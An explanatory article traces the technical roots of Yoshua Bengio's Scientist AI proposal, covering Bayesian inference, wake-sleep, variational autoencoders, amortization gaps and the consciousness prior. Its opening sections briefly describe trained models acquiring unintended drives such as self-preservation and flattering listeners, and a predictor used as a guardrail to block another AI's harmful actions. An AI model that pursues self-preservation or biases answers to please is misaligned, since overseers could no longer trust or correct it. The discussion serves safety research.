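# The intellectual origins of scientist AI: from Bayesian deep learning and causal representation research to a safety proposal

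## What is scientist AI, and which older ideas does it combine?

Scientist AI is a proposed type of highly capable AI system that would explain data and answer questions with probabilities but have no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio conceived it, and LawZero, a non-profit he launched in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November 2026 essay *How to keep AI in check?*.

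The proposal responds to a worry about how companies train AI today. A language model first learns to continue human text, and developers then reinforce the responses that people rate highly. In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio argued that both stages give a model goals that nobody specified. A model that imitates people can pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and training for approval rewards it for pleasing the listener.

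Scientist AI has two main components, an Explainer and a Predictor. The Explainer proposes explanations. If the question is why a patient is coughing, it writes out candidate statements such as "the patient has pneumonia", along with claims about what causes what. The Predictor takes any statement, together with some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. It can answer at once or average over the Explainer's proposed explanations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses these names; *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divided the system somewhat differently, into a world model and an inference machine. Before training, a step called contextualization rewrites the text so that "a doctor wrote that the patient has pneumonia" stays distinct from "the patient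 has pneumonia". Training then compares predictions only with a fixed body of data, and the system is never rewarded or penalized for what its answers cause in the world, a restriction LawZero calls consequence invariance. According to *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, a training procedure that has no information about whether an estimate led to good or bad results cannot teach the estimator to bias its estimates toward the results someone would prefer. The Predictor may still forecast what its own answers would cause, since that is also a question about the world. Scientists could use such a system as a research tool, and developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks another AI's proposed action when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

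Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The research lab he founded at the Université de Montréal in 1993 grew into Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, which describes itself as the world's largest academic centre for deep learning. Bengio and his students at Mila wrote several of the papers behind Scientist AI. In March 2025, two years after he came to believe advanced AI could be catastrophic, he moved from scientific director of Mila to an advisory role. Mila (2025) said the change would give him more time for AI safety.

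### A doctor weighs two diagnoses

A medical example with invented figures can explain most of the vocabulary. A doctor is trying to tell whether a patient with a bad cough has bronchitis or pneumonia. Of every hundred such patients, ninety have bronchitis and ten have pneumonia. These starting figures are the prior probabilities. Through the stethoscope, the doctor hears crackles, which occur in 80% of pneumonia cases and 10% of bronchitis cases. The doctor must now work out how likely pneumonia is, given the crackles.

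Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

For pneumonia the top line is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. For bronchitis it is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The bottom line is the sum of the two, 0.17, so the probability of pneumonia is 0.08 / 0.17, or about 47%. This is the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis after taking the data into account. Crackles are eight times as common in pneumonia, and bronchitis is still slightly ahead because it started so far in front. If the doctor then finds a high fever, which 60% of pneumonia patients and 20% of bronchitis patients have, the posterior for pneumonia rises to 73%. (This assumes that fever and crackles are unrelated once the disease is fixed.)

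In Scientist AI, theories about the world take the place of diagnoses. Nobody has a count of how often each theory has turned out true, so Bengio, Cohen and colleagues base the prior on length instead. A theory's prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. A long theory can still end up more probable than shorter ones, but only if it fits the data much better.

Keeping the whole posterior, rather than only the most likely theory, can change whether a guardrail blocks an action. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example is considering sending the patient, who has crackles and no temperature reading yet, home without antibiotics. If 20% of untreated pneumonia patients end up in hospital, against 1% of those with bronchitis, weighting each figure by its posterior probability gives a risk of 0.47 × 0.20 + 0.53 × 0.01, or about 10%. A doctor who considered only the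 likelier diagnosis, bronchitis, would put the risk at 1%. A guardrail with a 5% limit would block the plan under the first estimate and allow it under the second. A central complaint of Bengio and colleagues in 2025 was that ordinary training allows a neural network to put all its weight on one explanation when several fit the data equally well.

The disease itself is a latent variable, which nobody observes and the doctor must infer from visible signs. Similarly, when a patient says she has never smoked, the doctor observes her statement, but whether she has ever smoked is latent. Embarrassment might explain her statement as well as the truth would. Contextualization applies this distinction to almost everything in the training text. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages asserting that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on those pages would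 come to repeat the claim. After contextualization, the pages are evidence about the people who wrote them, and the shape of the Earth is a separate question that measurements and other sources can settle.

A causal model adds direction, using a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable in it has a causal mechanism, the stable process by which its direct causes produce it. Here one arrow runs from pneumonia to crackles and another from pneumonia to fever. The direction matters when somebody acts. Suppose the doctor takes the patient's temperature and finds no high fever. That is evidence against pneumonia, and the posterior falls from 47% to 31%. If the doctor had first given a drug that reliably brings down any fever, the same finding would leave the posterior at 47%, because the temperature would depend on the drug and give no information about the disease. Giving the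 drug is an intervention: an outside change to one variable or mechanism that leaves the other mechanisms as they were. Nobody could distinguish these two cases using only statistics on how often fever and pneumonia occur together. Bengio warned in his 2023 essay *AI Scientists* that any dataset, even an infinite one, fits many causal theories unless it includes experiments on every variable, and that those theories may predict different effects for the same action.

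Agency is the degree to which a system chooses actions to bring about outcomes it prefers. A doctor who says "47%" because the evidence supports that figure shows very little agency, but one who says "70%" to get a reluctant patient to accept antibiotics is using the estimate to bring about an outcome, even if the motive is kind. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for one outcome over another) and intelligence. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, has no preference if it is trained simply to match the data, but it has one if its designers give one category double weight. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have few affordances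 and, if the design works, no goal-directedness.

That last condition is hard to maintain, because a user can ask the system which action would best achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The loop as a whole is then an agent, even if the Predictor inside it has no goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and counted it as a form of misuse to guard against. By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio was planning to build agents on top of the Predictor, with safeguards.

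### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

The denominator in the doctor example had two terms. If there were twenty possible conditions and a patient could have any combination of them, there would be 2^20 hypotheses, a little over a million, which a computer can handle. With three hundred yes-or-no statements, the combinations outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. The number of possible causal models grows even faster. There are about 4 × 10^18 ways to draw arrows among ten variables without creating a loop.

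Comparing two theories is easy because the denominator is the same for both and cancels out. Calculating the probability of either one is harder, because the denominator is a sum over all possible theories, including those nobody has written down. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with wet grass. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained. To say how likely it is that it rained, given wet grass, one has to consider other causes, such as snow, sleet or a sprinkler. The board game Go shows the same gap between knowing how something works and answering questions about it. Its rules fit on a page, but no computer can work out perfect play.

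Researchers therefore approximate the posterior. One family of methods, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves from hypothesis to hypothesis in small random steps and visits the probable ones more often. It can be slow, and it can get stuck near one good explanation without finding another. Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance by training a network on many examples. The network can then quickly give an approximate posterior for any new input, much as an experienced clinician recognises a pattern at the bedside. In *AI Scientists*, Bengio noted that the network does not need to list every theory. It is enough for it to produce theories one at a time, each with a frequency that roughly matches its posterior probability.

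It is an open question how far these methods will scale. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the methods had so far handled only short theories in specialised domains, using networks much smaller than those of the leading AI models.

### Where the parts came from

Scientist AI combines four lines of earlier research. Work on neural approximations to Bayesian inference supplies its fast estimates. Bengio's research on "system 2" deep learning concerns the slow, deliberate reasoning that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman contrasted with the quick intuition of "system 1". In Scientist AI, the Explainer does this reasoning. Causal representation learning studies how a machine could discover the variables and mechanisms of a causal model from raw data. Generative flow networks can sample theories in proportion to their probability. Bengio and colleagues also liken their 2025 design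 to an idea from outside his field, the AI "oracle", a machine that only answers questions. Safety researchers had been discussing oracles for more than a decade.

- **1995:** Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan and colleagues publish the Helmholtz machine, in which one network learns to infer the hidden causes that another uses to generate data.
- **2013–14:** Two teams independently develop the variational autoencoder, which makes amortized inference practical in deep learning.
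- **2017:** Bengio proposes the consciousness prior, the assumption that useful statements about the world involve only a few high-level variables at a time.
- **2019:** Bengio and colleagues test whether the speed of adaptation after an intervention reveals causal direction, and Bengio lectures on system-2 deep learning.
- **2021:** Bernhard Schölkopf, Bengio and colleagues set out a programme for causal representation learning.
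- **2021:** Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduce the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which builds objects step by step, each with probability proportional to a given reward.
- **2022:** Tristan Deleu and colleagues use a GFlowNet to sample causal graphs from an approximate posterior.
- **2023:** Bengio publishes *AI Scientists*, his first sketch of a safe AI modelled on a theoretical scientist.
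- **2024:** Bengio and colleagues derive bounds on the probability that an action causes harm.
- **2025:** The full Scientist AI proposal appears in February, and LawZero launches in June.
- **2026:** LawZero releases a formal safety argument for the Predictor in July.

The best evidence that one entry led to the next is a later work that cites an earlier one or adopts its method by name. The order of these dates alone does not show influence. *AI Scientists* is a clear case. Its footnotes cite the 2022 paper by Deleu and colleagues as a step toward Bayesian inference with large networks, and in the text Bengio names system-2 reasoning as a topic that had driven much of his recent research. A citation may be only a courtesy, so it also matters how the later work uses what it cites.

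Later recollections are weaker evidence. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter of October 2026, Bengio (2026) recalled that he had long "minimized the arguments of some of my colleagues" about danger, until ChatGPT came out. Nobody is better placed to report his motives, but he was writing years later, in a letter meant to persuade researchers to quit their jobs. People who have changed their minds also tend to remember the change as simpler than it was.

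Resemblance alone is the weakest evidence that one idea came from another. For example, the Helmholtz machine pairs a network that generates data from hidden causes with one that infers those causes, and Scientist AI also has a component that proposes hidden explanations for what it observes. The newer design may descend from the older one, or anyone who tries to infer hidden causes with neural networks may arrive at something similar.

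## How did neural networks learn to approximate Bayesian inference?

*The Helmholtz Machine* (Dayan, Hinton and colleagues, 1995) introduced a model made up of a generative network and a recognition network. *The "Wake-Sleep" Algorithm for Unsupervised Neural Networks* (Hinton, Dayan and colleagues, 1995) gave a simple way to train it. The machine is named after the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. Its training objective has the same form as his free energy in thermodynamics, and he also held that perception relies on an internal model of how sensations arise.

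The generative network takes settings for a set of hidden on-off units, its latent variables, and produces an observation such as an image. The recognition network takes an image and produces, for each hidden unit, a probability that the unit was on. Training aims to make the real images probable under the generative network, which means raising log p(x), the log-likelihood of each image x. But p(x) is the denominator in Bayes' rule, and computing it requires summing p(x, z) over every possible setting z of the hidden units. Fifty units already have about 10^15 settings, too many to sum over in practice.

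### A lower bound on the log-likelihood

The recognition network offers a way around the sum. Write q(z|x) for the probabilities it produces, then multiply and divide by them:

log p(x) = log Σ q(z|x) × [p(x, z) / q(z|x)]

The sum runs over all z, and it is now an average, weighted by q. The logarithm curves downward, so the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). Therefore:

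log p(x) ≥ Σ q(z|x) log [p(x, z) / q(z|x)]

The right-hand side is the variational lower bound. A computer can estimate it from a few samples of z, because p(x, z) is easy to calculate for any one setting. Replacing p(x, z) with p(z|x) × p(x) shows how far the bound falls short:

bound = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) || p(z|x))

The last term is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. KL(q || p) is the average, under q, of log(q/p). It is zero if the distributions match and positive otherwise. Raising the bound while holding the generative network fixed therefore brings q closer to the true posterior.

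We can check this with the doctor's figures from earlier. Crackles had a total probability of 0.17, and log 0.17 is −1.77. A recognition network that ignored the crackles and always output "10% pneumonia, 90% bronchitis" would give a bound of 0.1 × log 0.8 + 0.9 × log 0.1, or −2.09. With the exact posterior, 47% pneumonia and 53% bronchitis, the bound equals log 0.17.

A network also does better on the bound if it keeps several explanations. Hinton and colleagues described training as a search for the shortest message from which a receiver could reconstruct the image. They wrote that the recognition network can do better than always picking the shortest description. If two descriptions take 4 bits each, choosing between them at random reduces the effective length to 3 bits. The effective length is lowest when the network chooses each description with its posterior probability.

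### Training in two phases

The wake-sleep algorithm alternates between real data and data generated by the model. In the wake phase, the recognition network receives a real image and samples a set of hidden causes. The algorithm then adjusts the generative network's weights to make that image and those causes more probable, which raises the bound.

In the sleep phase, the generative network runs without an image and produces what Hinton and colleagues called a "fantasy", an invented set of causes and the image they generate. Because the causes are known, the recognition network can learn from the fantasy as from a labelled example. It receives the image and adjusts its weights to raise the probability it assigns to those causes.

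Hinton and colleagues trained ten such machines on 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits, one for each digit, with 700 examples each. They assigned each new image to the digit whose machine gave it the shortest description. The error rate was 4.8%, compared with 5.6% for a conventional network trained with labels and 6.7% for a method that looks up the most similar known image.

They also noted that early in training the fantasies look little like real data, so the recognition network trains on the wrong images. Another weakness they listed is that the network treats the hidden units within a layer as independent of one another, given the layer below. It can then describe n units with n numbers instead of 2^n − 1, but it cannot represent a posterior in which either of two causes explains the image, but not both together.

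A further problem lies in what the sleep phase optimises. It raises the average of log q(z|x) over pairs of causes and images from the generative network. For any one image, the causes in those pairs follow the posterior p(z|x), so the average is:

Σ p(z|x) log q(z|x) = −KL(p(z|x) || q(z|x)) + Σ p(z|x) log p(z|x)

The final term does not depend on q. The sleep phase therefore minimises KL(p || q), whereas the bound requires minimising KL(q || p). Hinton and colleagues acknowledged the swap in an endnote. Researchers now usually call KL(p || q) the forward direction and KL(q || p) the reverse.

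### A leak or a broken sensor

To see how different the results can be, suppose an alarm in a chemical plant sounds only if there is a gas leak or the sensor has failed, and that these two causes are equally likely and never occur together. When the alarm sounds, the posterior is 0.5 on a leak alone and 0.5 on a sensor fault alone. The recognition network must treat the two causes as independent, so it can assign a probability to each but cannot represent that one rules out the other.

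| Leak | Sensor fault | True posterior | Reverse direction (the bound) | Forward direction (the sleep phase) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| no | yes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| yes | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The reverse direction averages log(q/p) under q, so the divergence is infinite if q gives any probability to an impossible combination. The only independent approximations that avoid this put all the probability on one explanation. The network settles on either the sensor fault or the leak, depending on where training started, and the divergence is log(1/0.5) = log 2. The forward direction averages log(p/q) under p, so the divergence is infinite if q gives zero probability to something that could be true. The best independent approximation gives each cause a 50% probability. Each of the four combinations then gets 25%, so half the probability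 is on combinations that cannot occur. The divergence is log(0.5/0.25), which is also log 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Each solution has infinite divergence in the other direction.

Suppose a guardrail must decide whether the plant may restart. Restarting has a 20% chance of causing an explosion if there is a leak, and no chance if only the sensor is broken. A leak is 50% likely, so the true risk is 10%. An approximation that has dropped the leak puts the risk at zero, so the guardrail allows the restart. The evenly spread approximation still gives a leak a 50% chance, so it gets the risk right. But it can get combinations wrong. It puts the chance of a leak with a working sensor at 25%, when the true chance is 50%.

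The penalty for dropping an explanation is smaller when the explanation is less likely. If the leak had a posterior of 10%, ignoring it would add only log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, to the reverse KL divergence. This is awkward for a system meant to be cautious, because an action may do serious harm under a rare explanation. An approximation that has dropped the leak also shows no uncertainty about it, so it looks the same as one that excludes the leak for good reason.

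Hinton and colleagues answered the independence problem by pointing out that the wake phase also changes the generative network. Among models that fit the data equally well, it favours those whose posteriors the recognition network can match. On a toy problem with images of bars, the remaining divergence was only 0.08 bits. This solution is sensible for compressing images, but it is less suited to finding out what causes what, because the learned model of the world depends partly on which explanations are easy for the recognition network to infer.

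### Variational autoencoders and the reparameterization trick

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, criticised wake-sleep for optimising two objectives that together do not form a bound on the likelihood. They instead trained both networks to optimise such a bound, and called the method the variational autoencoder. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), at Google DeepMind, reached the same method independently in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*.

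Its recognition network, or encoder, receives an image and produces a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable, which is now a continuous number. The program samples a value for each latent variable from those bell curves. The generative network, or decoder, receives the sampled values and produces a probability for each pixel. Both networks adjust their weights to raise one quantity, the bound in a rearranged form:

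bound = average of log p(x|z) under q − KL(q(z|x) || p(z))

The average measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image, and the divergence penalises the encoder for straying from the prior p(z).

The obstacle was the sampling step. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which traces how a small change in each weight would change the final score. A random draw in the middle breaks the trace. Existing estimators could work around it, but their estimates were too noisy to be practical. Kingma and Welling instead drew the randomness separately:

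z = μ + σ × ε

Here μ and σ are the encoder's mean and standard deviation, and ε is random noise from a standard bell curve that does not depend on the encoder. Once ε has been drawn, z is an ordinary function of μ and σ. If μ rises by 0.01, so does z, and backpropagation can compute the effect on the score through the decoder. Writing z this way is called the reparameterization trick. Kingma and Welling compared their method with wake-sleep on handwritten digits and photographs of faces. In every comparison of the bound, their method learned faster and ended with a better bound.

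The trick fails for discrete latent variables. Suppose z is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. A program can draw ε uniformly between 0 and 1 and set z to 1 whenever ε is below 0.3. Raising 0.3 to 0.301 changes z in only one draw out of 1,000 on average, and in that draw z jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of z is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so backpropagation computes a gradient of zero for the encoder's probability. But the average score does change with that probability, at a rate equal to the score at z = 1 minus the score at z = 0.

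Kingma and Welling acknowledged that wake-sleep handles discrete latent variables more easily than their own method, since it never needs to send a gradient through a sample. This matters for Scientist AI because many of its latent variables would be discrete, such as whether a patient has pneumonia or whether a causal graph contains a particular arrow. Generative flow networks, which are closely related mathematically to variational inference, later gave Bengio's group another way to handle such variables.

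Rezende and colleagues described their recognition network as a form of amortized inference. They found that the network gave inaccurate answers on unseen data unless they added noise during training.

### Bengio's group returns to wake-sleep

The line reached Bengio's own laboratory within months. Bornschein and Bengio (2014), in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, kept the discrete variables and the two phases but gave the algorithm a new justification. They treated the recognition network as a source of proposals, which the generative network then scores. For each image the recognition network proposes K sets of causes, and each set z receives a weight:

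w = p(x, z) / q(z|x)

Each proposal is weighted by its joint probability with the image under the generative network, divided by its probability under the recognition network. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of p(x), as long as q gives some probability to every explanation that p allows. The weights are then rescaled to sum to one, and both networks learn from the weighted proposals. The generative network raises the probability of the image together with its likely causes, while the recognition network raises the probability of those causes given the image. The recognition update follows the forward direction, but uses real images instead of fantasies. Bornschein and Bengio showed that the original wake phase is the special case K = 1.

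The forward direction suits this method because reweighting can remove bad explanations but cannot add ones the recognition network never proposes. In the alarm example, half the proposals from the evenly spread approximation are impossible and receive a weight of zero. The others receive 0.5/0.25 = 2 times p(x). The average is p(x), the correct value, and the rescaled weights restore the even split between leak and sensor fault. If the recognition network has dropped the leak, every proposal is a sensor fault with a weight of half p(x). The average is then half p(x) and the leak stays missing, however many proposals are drawn.

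Bornschein and Bengio tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They reported the negative log-likelihood of unseen images in nats, where lower is better. A model with three hidden layers scored 101.3 with ordinary wake-sleep and 90.1 with reweighting. Replacing the independent recognition network with one that chooses each hidden unit in light of the units already chosen brought the score to 88.9. Such a network could represent the alarm posterior exactly, by first deciding whether there is a leak and then setting the sensor fault to the opposite. On a smaller three-layer model they compared ways of training the recognition network:

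- no training: 171.4
- sleep phase only: 93.4
- wake phase only: 92.8
- both phases: 91.9

Five proposals per image were usually enough. The gains were largest for deep models, and reweighting made essentially no difference on one model with a single layer of latent variables.

*Reweighted Wake-Sleep* links Bengio to the Helmholtz machine by citation and by method, since it describes its method as a generalisation of wake-sleep. His group continued the work in *Bidirectional Helmholtz Machines* (2016), and *Natural Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (2020), a further extension, cites both papers. Scientist AI's pairing of a generator with an inference network is therefore unlikely to be an accidental rediscovery. However, a shared author is weaker evidence than a citation, and eleven years separate *Reweighted Wake-Sleep* from the full proposal.

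### What amortization costs

A network that answers every question in one pass will do worse on some questions than a separate calculation for each would. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud measured this loss in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) by dividing the difference between the bound and the true log-likelihood into two parts. The approximation gap is the part that remains even with the best distribution of the permitted kind, such as the best independent bell curves. The amortization gap is the further loss from using the encoder's answer instead of that best distribution. To separate the two, they trained an autoencoder, then set the encoder aside and optimised the distribution for each image individually.

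| Training images | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, simplified | 14.75 | 37.47 |

On the photographs, most of the error came from the encoder. Allowing more flexible distributions reduced the approximation gap there to 1.60 nats but left the amortization gap at 42.12. These figures rest on only 100 images because the calculation required so much computation. Cremer and colleagues also confirmed, as Hinton's group had expected in 1995, that the generative network adapts to the approximation. When a model was trained with independent bell curves, its true posteriors became more like them.

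A bigger encoder cut the gap on Fashion-MNIST from 4.22 to 3.09 nats, but it overfitted and did worse on unseen images than a model with a smaller encoder and a more flexible distribution. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argued for deliberately limiting the encoder, because the restriction can stop both networks from memorising the training set.

Later work suggests that much of the gap depends on design. *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026) points to conditions under which a sufficiently expressive encoder eliminates the amortization gap, though the approximation gap generally remains. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studied networks that take in a whole set of n data points. Part of the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the network averages the points' features, and to 1/n² if it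 averages products of features. In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026), a second network adjusts the encoder for each input, which reduces the gap and still takes only one pass.

A gap that persists can also damage the generative model. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) proves, for a class of statistical models, that the gap adds an error to the fitted model, and that this error grows with the square root of the gap. Cutting the gap a hundredfold would cut this error only tenfold. If something similar holds for Scientist AI, poor inference during training would distort its theories as well as its answers.

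### The two directions in recent tests

Scientists still use the idea behind the sleep phase. They run a simulator, for instance of an epidemic, many times with known settings and train a network to recover the settings from the output. According to *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026), the trained network then gives posteriors for new data almost instantly. Training usually minimizes the forward divergence on simulated examples, as the sleep phase did on fantasies in 1995.

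*Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025), which had two Mila researchers among its five authors, compared the two directions on the same tasks. Its networks received a whole dataset and produced a posterior over the parameters of a model that might explain the data. In a small problem with two interchangeable clusters, networks trained with the forward direction found both ways of labelling them, while those trained with the reverse direction found only one, much as in the alarm example.

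On larger problems, training in the reverse direction worked better instead. On a nonlinear regression task with 25 inputs, the best-performing type of network had a prediction error of 539 when trained in the forward direction and 103 in the reverse direction, compared with 98 for slow sampling and 832 for guessing from the prior. Mittal and colleagues suggest that the forward direction fails here because it averages over many separate solutions, and the average of several good solutions can be a bad one.

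The forward direction also did badly when the assumed model was wrong. It needs examples with known causes, so Mittal and colleagues could train it only on simulations, whereas the reverse direction can learn from real data. In one test with a wrong model, the forward error was 8.56 and the reverse error was 0.12. The reverse error fell to 0.055 after training on data from the true source. Reweighted wake-sleep partly avoids this problem because its wake phase follows the forward direction on real observations, but it still relies on the assumed model to weight the proposals.

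These results are a concern for a cautious predictor, which needs to keep rival explanations but would face problems with far more than 25 inputs. However, they do not show that the reverse direction recovered the posterior. Mittal and colleagues also measured the distance from each approximation to samples produced by slow methods, which are themselves an imperfect reference. On the 25-input task, the distance was 36.3 for the forward direction, 36.0 for the reverse, and 36.5 for the prior itself. The reverse-trained network therefore predicted well even though its posterior was hardly closer to the reference than the prior was.

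## What did the consciousness prior and system-2 deep learning propose?

A variational autoencoder learns its own latent variables, but nothing in its training makes them correspond to things people have words for, such as a disease or a ball. In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) proposed an assumption that might produce this correspondence: a useful statement about the world combines only a few high-level variables. By "consciousness" he meant awareness at a particular moment, the things a person is attending to and could put into words. He set aside the question of subjective experience.

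### From a large state to a single thought

The proposal starts with a network F that reads observations one at a time:

h_t = F(s_t, h_{t−1})

Here s_t is the observation at time t, and h_t is a very large vector that summarises the present and the recent past. Bengio compared it to the content of almost the whole brain. Another network, C, derives a much smaller "conscious state" from it:

c_t = C(h_t, c_{t−1}, z_t)

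C uses attention, which scores each element of a set for relevance and passes on mainly the high-scoring ones. Bengio had helped introduce attention in 2014 for machine translation, where the next French word usually depends on a few words of the English sentence. The previous thought, c_{t−1}, influences the selection, so one thought can lead to another. The random noise z_t lets the same situation produce different thoughts, which Bengio considered useful for exploring interpretations and sampling predictions.

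Suppose a camera films someone stacking blocks near the edge of a table. The large state might hold the position and colour of every block, the lighting and the person's movements. The conscious state might hold only the pile and the table edge, combined into the prediction that the pile will fall off. Bengio suggested falling blocks as a test because people can often predict whether a pile will end up on or off a table, even when they cannot say where each block will land. Predicting every pixel in the scene would be extremely difficult.

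A verifier network, V, later checks the thought:

V(h_t, c_{t−k})

The function V takes the present state and a thought from k steps earlier, and returns a number measuring how consistent they are. Bengio suggested that this number could estimate the probability that the earlier statement is true. If the blocks are now on the floor, V should return a high value for the earlier thought "the pile will fall off".

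The verifier also has to identify which variable a prediction was about. Suppose the earlier thought was that a patient's temperature would be 37 degrees, and it turns out to be 39.5. A system that pairs predictions with observations by similarity might not pair these two, because the numbers differ, and so miss an error it could have learned from. Bengio proposed storing each element as a key, which names the variable, and a value. The verifier can then match the keys and compare the values.

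The verifier V resembles Scientist AI's Predictor, and C's random proposals resemble the Explainer's candidate explanations. But Bengio mentions only system-2 reasoning in *AI Scientists*, which connects that essay to this general line of research, not to these particular equations. The tasks also differ, since V checks predictions against later observations, while the Predictor must also judge statements that nobody can check directly.

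### Why accuracy cannot choose the thoughts

Checking predictions helps the network improve them, but Bengio pointed out that it does not give C a good way to choose what to predict. Suppose attention selects a variable B and uses it to predict a variable A. The natural score is log P(A|B), which is zero when the network is certain and right, and negative otherwise. If leaning piles fall 80% of the time, the best possible average score for predicting their fall is −0.50. Predicting that the wall behind the table will still be white scores zero every time, so an attention mechanism that learned from this score alone would attend to the wall.

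In a revision dated 1 December 2019, Bengio mentioned mutual information as a possible part of a better score. It measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. The wall's colour would then score zero because it was never in doubt. If half of all piles lean, and 80% of leaning piles but only 20% of upright ones fall, seeing whether a pile leans provides 0.28 bits of information about whether it will fall. But mutual information can also give trivial relationships a high score. Two neighbouring pixels usually carry a lot of information about each other, though little of it is worth thinking about.

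Bengio also suggested rewarding variety, so that thoughts would cover many subjects. He wrote that the reward an acting agent earns could ultimately train the agent's attention. Scientist AI could not adopt that last idea as it stands, because its training must never reward an answer for its effects on the world. Both versions of the paper left the choice of objective open.

Neither the 2017 version of "The Consciousness Prior" nor its 2019 revision reported experiments. In the 2017 version, Bengio recommended starting with toy problems, without language, and comparing the results with standard reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

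Xu, Feng and colleagues (2019), an outside team, tried part of the idea in *Neural Consciousness Flow*, which extended the prior to knowledge graphs. These are databases of facts such as "Montreal, located in, Canada", and the model fills in a missing last entry. It starts with all its attention on the first entry, spreads that attention along the graph's links, and keeps only the most attended entries at each step. An entry's final attention is the probability that it is the answer. Xu and colleagues reported that the model significantly outperformed earlier methods and could handle very large graphs on a single laptop. This supports the idea that attending to a few concepts saves computation. It does not test whether the prior helps a network discover concepts, because the concepts in a knowledge graph are already named.

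### The sparse factor graph

The 2019 revision restated the prior as an assumption about probabilities. A factor graph expresses a joint distribution, the probability of every combination of values, as a product:

P(S) = f_1(S_1) × f_2(S_2) × … / Z

S is the full set of variables. Each factor f_j depends only on a subset S_j, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This form can represent any distribution if a factor can include every variable. The consciousness prior is the assumption that all the subsets are small, which makes the graph sparse.

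The doctor's calculation from earlier already has this form:

P(disease, crackles, fever) = P(disease) × P(crackles | disease) × P(fever | disease)

No factor contains more than two variables, and Z is 1. The probability that a patient has pneumonia and both signs, for example, is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.048. No factor links crackles directly to fever, but the two are related through the disease, so 39% of patients with crackles have a high fever, compared with 24% of all patients. The difference in size between a full table of probabilities and the factored form grows quickly with the number of variables. With twenty signs instead of two, the full table would need 2,097,151 numbers and the factored form 41.

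Bengio added that most factors should be strong, meaning that some of the variables in a factor allow a confident prediction of the others. Otherwise the statement would not be worth making. He contrasted this with work on variational autoencoders that tries to make the latent variables independent of one another. Everyday concepts such as "fork" and "knife" are not independent, since they tend to turn up together.

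In this account, the factor graph represents beliefs about the world, and attention is a way to compute with them. A system can attend to the few variables in one factor, work out what follows, and move on to the next. It never has to write out the whole graph, and it can create new factors when it needs them.

Bengio's main evidence for sparsity was language. Sentences contain few words, and so do the facts and rules of symbolic AI, an older approach in which people program knowledge explicitly. But sentences may be short because people have small working memories, in which case their length is evidence about people, not the world. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) gives a partial answer. The sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" involves very few variables but makes a strong prediction, whereas three pixels of an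 image seldom determine a fourth. So some parts of the world do seem to have sparse structure when described with the right variables. Goyal and Bengio accept that other knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, mostly cannot be put into words and would need different machinery.

### A bottleneck from neuroscience

The revision also tied the prior to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed. In this theory, specialised processors in the brain work in parallel and compete for a shared workspace with limited capacity, and the brain broadcasts whatever enters the workspace to all the processors. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) illustrates the theory with a well-known experiment in which people counting basketball passes in a video can miss a gorilla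 in the scene. According to the theory, information about the gorilla may lose the competition to enter the workspace.

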